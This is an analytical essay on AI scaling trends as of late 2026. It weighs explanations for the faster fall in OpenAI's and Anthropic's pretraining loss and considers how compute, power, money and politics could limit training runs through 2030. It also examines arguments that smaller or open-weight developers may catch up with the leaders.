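Kaplan published the loss of Anthropic's models from Claude 1 to its latest internal ones and placed the graph beside OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test data and units.

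Suppose, for example, that two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same document. If one company's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the first company reports a loss of 1.00 per token and the second 0.80. The loss also depends on the document, since code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a novel.

METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If the industry had run out of useful text, or if the scaling laws had failed, Anthropic's progress should have stopped too. OpenAI's plateau therefore looks like the result of a problem at the company or a choice it made.

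Kaplan also reports that large-scale RL raised Anthropic's capability scores, including the ECI, while hardly changing its loss.

### More compute and two years of stored-up research

The simplest explanation for the 2026 fall is that OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs. In 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had used less. OpenAI had already lowered its loss with GPT-4.5, a larger base model, but it then released models that took less compute to train and had a loss close to GPT-4's. Part of the fall in early 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to the loss it had reached a year before.

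GPT-6 Astra also costs users 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The higher price is consistent with a larger model, though companies set prices for many reasons.

On LessWrong, gw attributes the faster fall to both extra compute and a backlog of research. According to gw, OpenAI first fixed its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary human research and used chips it already had for one or more larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "brings together years of research". About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for another of the largest runs if, as outsiders estimate, these take three or four months.

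gw criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out. The criticism seems reasonable, because the explanation accounts for both the flat stretch and the sudden fall without any new force.

More compute and better methods may also have made each other more effective. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but is worth four times the compute at 10²⁵. If OpenAI collected several methods like this while its training runs stayed small, it would have gained most of their benefit when it trained a larger model. Nobody could then say how much of the gain came from compute and how much from the methods.

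If gw is right that the faster fall comes from a backlog of ideas and spare chips, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used them up. The steep stretch covers less than a year, which is too short to tell whether this will happen.

### Better data or a misleading test

Better training text could also lower the loss. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better data in small models, which works out at about 1.5 times a year. Better data would be part of the backlog if several years of these improvements were introduced in a single run, which could cause a sudden break. Steady progress at that rate wouldn't.

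Developers still adjust the share of code in the training text, according to Raschka. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has improved much less at other things. Newer models have also been trained on newer public code, so they may recognize software libraries that were absent from GPT-4's training data. Either effect would lower the published loss without an equal gain in general ability.

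According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. This matters less for comparing models because they were all tested on the same code, so an unusually easy file helps them all. Still, a small sample could exaggerate the progress of models that happen to be good at the kinds of code in it.

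A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the flat stretch. The company used a larger vocabulary from GPT-4o onward, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. If the new vocabulary split the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91/0.95 = 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that still scored 0.91 would really have improved by 5%.

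Correcting for this would make the years before 2026 look less flat and the acceleration smaller. It wouldn't remove the fall after GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again. A pure measurement error is also less likely because Anthropic's curve shows a similar but weaker change on different data.

### How much research AI systems are doing

The most consequential explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. If so, each model could help developers build the next one sooner, and loss might keep falling quickly without a matching increase in compute.

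AI has clearly changed how much code researchers produce. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is smaller than eightfold because research involves more than writing code. As an illustration, if coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would speed up by

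1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8 times

Even twice the productivity needn't mean twice the progress. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply more of them.

Researchers' own estimates of the speed-up from AI vary. METR cites an estimate of around fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview and one of around twofold from one of its own studies, and says both documents urge great caution. People can easily notice that a task took less time, but they can't observe how long a year's research would have taken without AI.

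In November 2026 METR examined Anthropic's progress more directly, with access to company data that it mostly could not publish. Models had recently been improving by 29 points a year on Anthropic's own capability index, and METR concluded that the trend had steepened. That rate can't be compared directly with the roughly 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the upper end of Epoch AI's. Todd pays more attention to Anthropic's index for this question because coding agents are more useful for AI research.

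Two LessWrong users questioned what the steeper trend means. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. The data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump may simply be a benefit of scale. METR had argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, and dprkay agrees that the slope changed too, though by less if there was also a jump.

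nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply got the gain from RL on reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break in 2024, because they were too weak then, so AI help may not be needed to explain Anthropic's. This is a strong objection to using the capability scores as evidence of faster research. It can't explain the loss curves, though, because loss doesn't depend on RL.

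Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

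In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. AI may have become more useful since the October report, or he may have been counting ordinary help with coding as self-improvement. The October report is better evidence because it included measurements, but it describes only one company.

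The timing also limits how much AI could have contributed to the start of OpenAI's acceleration. If the training run for a March 2026 model took three or four months, it began in late 2025, and OpenAI had to choose most of the methods before that. Agents then were much weaker than those of late 2026. They could have helped engineers write and debug the training software but are unlikely to have produced two years' worth of ideas.

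AI could have contributed more to the later models. Patel and Han mention an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent can change the mix of text, train a small model on it and check whether that model does better. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, with AI contributing, could conceivably come as early as 2027.

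### The compute behind each point

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka wants to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, the curves can't show how the larger models' losses compare with what the scaling laws predicted.

The size of the fall doesn't reveal the compute either, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.178 when developers split their compute well. If the same exponent applied to OpenAI's code, the increase in compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 would be

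increase = ((0.91 − *E*) / (0.76 − *E*))^(1/0.178)

where *E* is the floor. Better methods and data can replace some of the compute, so the result is an increase in effective compute, the amount that would have been needed with GPT-4's methods.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's loss above the floor | Later model's loss above the floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5-fold |
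| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 40-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 1,100-fold |

The same published losses could therefore mean that OpenAI got a large improvement from little extra compute, or that it needed a thousand times as much. For comparison, if OpenAI's compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, as the industry's did, it would have risen almost 300-fold, not counting better methods.

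The curves show that GPT-4's loss on this code was at least 0.15 above the floor. Models in 2023 still had a substantial amount to learn from text, and progress in pretraining resumed after the flat years that followed. This supports Sutskever's claim that AI would keep improving without a stall, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scaling.

Companies could answer that without revealing their methods in detail. They could publish the compute used to train each model, along with the loss of a smaller model trained with the newest methods. Outsiders could then separate the effect of compute from the effect of the methods by comparing models that differ in only one of the two.

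## Forecasts to 2030: how long compute can grow and whether small budgets catch up

In 2026, OpenAI probably needed larger training runs to lower its models' loss. How long companies can keep enlarging their runs depends on chips, electricity and money.

### Training runs are outgrowing the chip supply

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows 5-fold a year. Training cost grows 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

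The largest run therefore takes a growing share of the world's AI chips. Suppose, as an illustration, that it now uses 5% of the available compute:

share after *t* years = 5% × (5/2.5)^*t* = 5% × 2^*t*

The share in the example reaches 40% after three years and 100% after 4.3. No company could reach 100%, because its rivals and its own customers need chips too. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that the largest company might hold a third of US AI data-center power and use 80% of that for training, so one run might use about 26% of the total. The share in the example would reach 26% after 2.4 years.

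The example simplifies a lot. The 5% is made up, and chips sold in a quarter are not the same as chips installed, though both grow at the same rate if sales keep rising steadily. Developers can also get more from the same chips by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic. The 5-fold rate is an average since 2020, so growth may already have slowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing power behind notable models at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the supply grew that fast, the share would take seven years to reach 100%.

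These details change the date, but training compute can't outgrow the chip supply forever. Once a run uses as large a share of chips as a company can spare, its compute can grow only 2.5-fold a year. If spending on chips also stopped rising, growth would fall to 1.49-fold a year, a quarter of the current pace on a logarithmic scale. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that growth will be three to four times slower after 2027–2029. At that pace, matching the increase in compute from the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

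Money may run short before chips do. OpenAI's large training runs for Orion reportedly cost about half a billion dollars each in 2024. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost over $900 billion. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A company wouldn't pay several times the price of the machine for one run on it, so training costs will have to grow more slowly.

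### The 2024 forecast, two years later

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year, the rate it estimated then. At that pace the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each possible constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
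|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 20 million to 400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits a training run because a model's layers work one after another, and each training step must finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, adding more helps little.

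Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta had trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts.

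The forecast still looks feasible in late 2026. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In the 2024 study, 100 million H100s would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 22 million, or 15 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Companies could reach that by doubling the capacity of the largest data center every year until the end of 2030. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, a 2.2-fold annual increase from Colossus 2. Chip production has also risen quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

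But companies can meet the 2024 forecast without continuing to increase compute 5-fold a year. By the same ratio, a run that used all of Colossus 2 could reach about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Four more years of 5-fold growth would take that to 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the most optimistic figure for chips in the table.

### Construction times, power grids and voters

Larger data centers also take longer to build. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that projects ten times larger would take years. At 5-fold a year, compute grows tenfold every 17 months, while a gigawatt data center takes about 25 months to build. A company that finished each data center before starting another ten times larger could grow its compute only 3-fold a year. It could start the next one sooner, but it would then have to commit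 tens of billions of dollars before seeing the results from the previous one. Construction can beat forecasts, though, as with Hyperion, which Epoch AI had expected in late 2029 or 2030.

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Their share is equivalent to an average of about 44 gigawatts. Training now takes about a third of AI's power, experiments another third and inference the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. If that split holds, training worldwide would get about 15 gigawatts of the increase, enough for two 6-gigawatt runs at a time.

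The agency blames delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In 2024, Epoch AI had already named packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and the agency doesn't expect companies to build them all.

Politics could slow growth too. In early November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Constantin 2026, in *Stanford AI100 report*). One company in Taiwan also makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power, so a single disruption there could halt growth everywhere. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends can still continue to 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not.

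### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, thinks companies are wrong to bet so heavily on growth in compute. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

Hooker points out that some small models now beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

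These examples compare new small models with old large ones, and they count parameters instead of compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so its training used about a fifth as much compute. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones still perform much better. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on answers written by R1, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. Hooker's examples show how quickly methods and data improve, but developers can apply the same improvements to large models.

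Hooker also argues that recent progress came from techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, training on preferences and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Many techniques do take little compute when they are new. But distillation needs a strong model to copy, as s1 needed Gemini, and companies often discover a technique with little compute and then scale it up. RL took little compute in R1-Zero, yet by mid-2025 xAI appeared to be using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

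Hooker also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable trends in only 39% of cases, which supports this objection. The best evidence on the other side is the top score on the ECI, which combines many tasks. That score has risen linearly since September 2024 while training compute grew exponentially, although better methods also contributed to the rise.

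Hooker expects future gains from inference compute, synthetic data and better interfaces between people and AI. The first two also use a lot of chips, so progress in them might change how companies use their data centers without reducing how many they need.

### The AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford, published a broader version of this case on 10 November 2026. Every five years it asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Hooker sat on the 12-person panel for this report, so it isn't fully independent support for the essay.

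*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the study's panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but concludes that it is running into limits on data and compute. Constantin summarizes that new high-quality data are running short and frontier models need too much expensive compute. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase.

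The strongest evidence against a data shortage appeared after the report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves suggest that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before, however much web text was left. A shortage may still come, but it hadn't stopped progress by December.

The financial warning is harder to dismiss. The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" because it found no effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. However, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) judge in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the growth in training compute. Both could be right, since a company's revenue can grow quickly while it still spends more than it earns. If investors lost patience, training runs would stop growing even if larger ones still produced better models.

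### The "Meek Models" argument

Diminishing returns could help small developers even if they never stop large ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that keeps raising its budget with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run. (Gundlach also led the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs.) Both follow a version of the Chinchilla law:

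*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^−0.155

Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better chips multiply the compute a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods make that compute worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The difference in loss after *t* years is

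gap = 1070 × ((3.9^*t* × 10²⁰)^−0.155 − (14^*t* × 10²⁰)^−0.155)

which gives these values:

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |

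The gap between the leader and the small developer widens at first because the leader's extra spending greatly reduces its loss. It then narrows because the leader has little loss left to remove, while shared progress keeps helping the small developer. Murray estimates in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* that the gap peaks after roughly five years, but the published formula and rates give 3.3 years.

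However, the small developer trails the leader by more and more years. Its model in year ten is only as good as the leader's was in year five. The argument is that this delay matters less and less because successive models differ by smaller amounts.

The result depends on the small developer getting the same improvements in methods as the leader. Companies keep many methods secret, and Gundlach's other study found that the largest gains grow with compute. If methods improved by only 10% a year at the small developer's scale but still 2.8-fold a year at the leader's, the gap after ten years would be 0.42 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the original paper's three authors, reply that the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress reaches everyone. But that could take decades, during which a company can do a great deal with its lead.

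The model also assumes that everyone learns from the same fixed distribution of text. RL and synthetic data break this assumption because they can teach skills that human text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds in these cases, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from RL.

A further problem is that a small gap in loss can hide a large gap in usefulness. By LeCun's formula for accumulated errors, a model with an error rate of *e* per step can complete tasks of *n* steps half the time, where

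*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69/*e*

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a task ten times as long. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between small and large budgets always shrinks toward zero on measures with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On measures without one, the larger budget's lead can last forever unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so most players gain nothing from a larger computer. But an AI company that wants to automate a month-long project may continue to find the largest model worth paying for.

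### Open-weight models and the leaders

Gundlach and colleagues tested their argument on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. When they sorted models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They called the evidence inconclusive. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the gap has to close once the leaders approach it.

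The gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones is better documented. On 3 December 2026, Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the lag had been roughly constant up to the spring. The difference in scores has been less steady, nearly closing in 2024 and then widening to 3.3% in 2025, according to the United Nations University.

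These figures show how well a company can compete with less compute, but not much about what a $1,000 budget can achieve, because open models come from companies that spend many millions. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the "Meek Models" calculation, a company with a tenth as much should be about ten months behind. A three-month lag would correspond to half the leaders' compute, and a lag of six to seven months to about a quarter. On these rough assumptions, the followers make up for a 2.5- to 5-fold shortfall in compute in some other way.

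Epoch AI considers three ways developers with less compute might catch up with the leaders. They could invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers. They could copy the leaders' methods, as DeepSeek and others did within months of o1, but the leaders can copy theirs too. The third way, distillation, means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It helps followers most, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it can cut the compute they need several-fold. It also requires little text. Developers can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

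Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than on real work, so the true lag could be longer than three months. The leaders could also keep their best models private or sell access only to selected customers, which would leave followers less to copy. Even unlimited copying only lets a follower catch up. Epoch AI argues that a follower would have to find better methods of its own to overtake the leaders.
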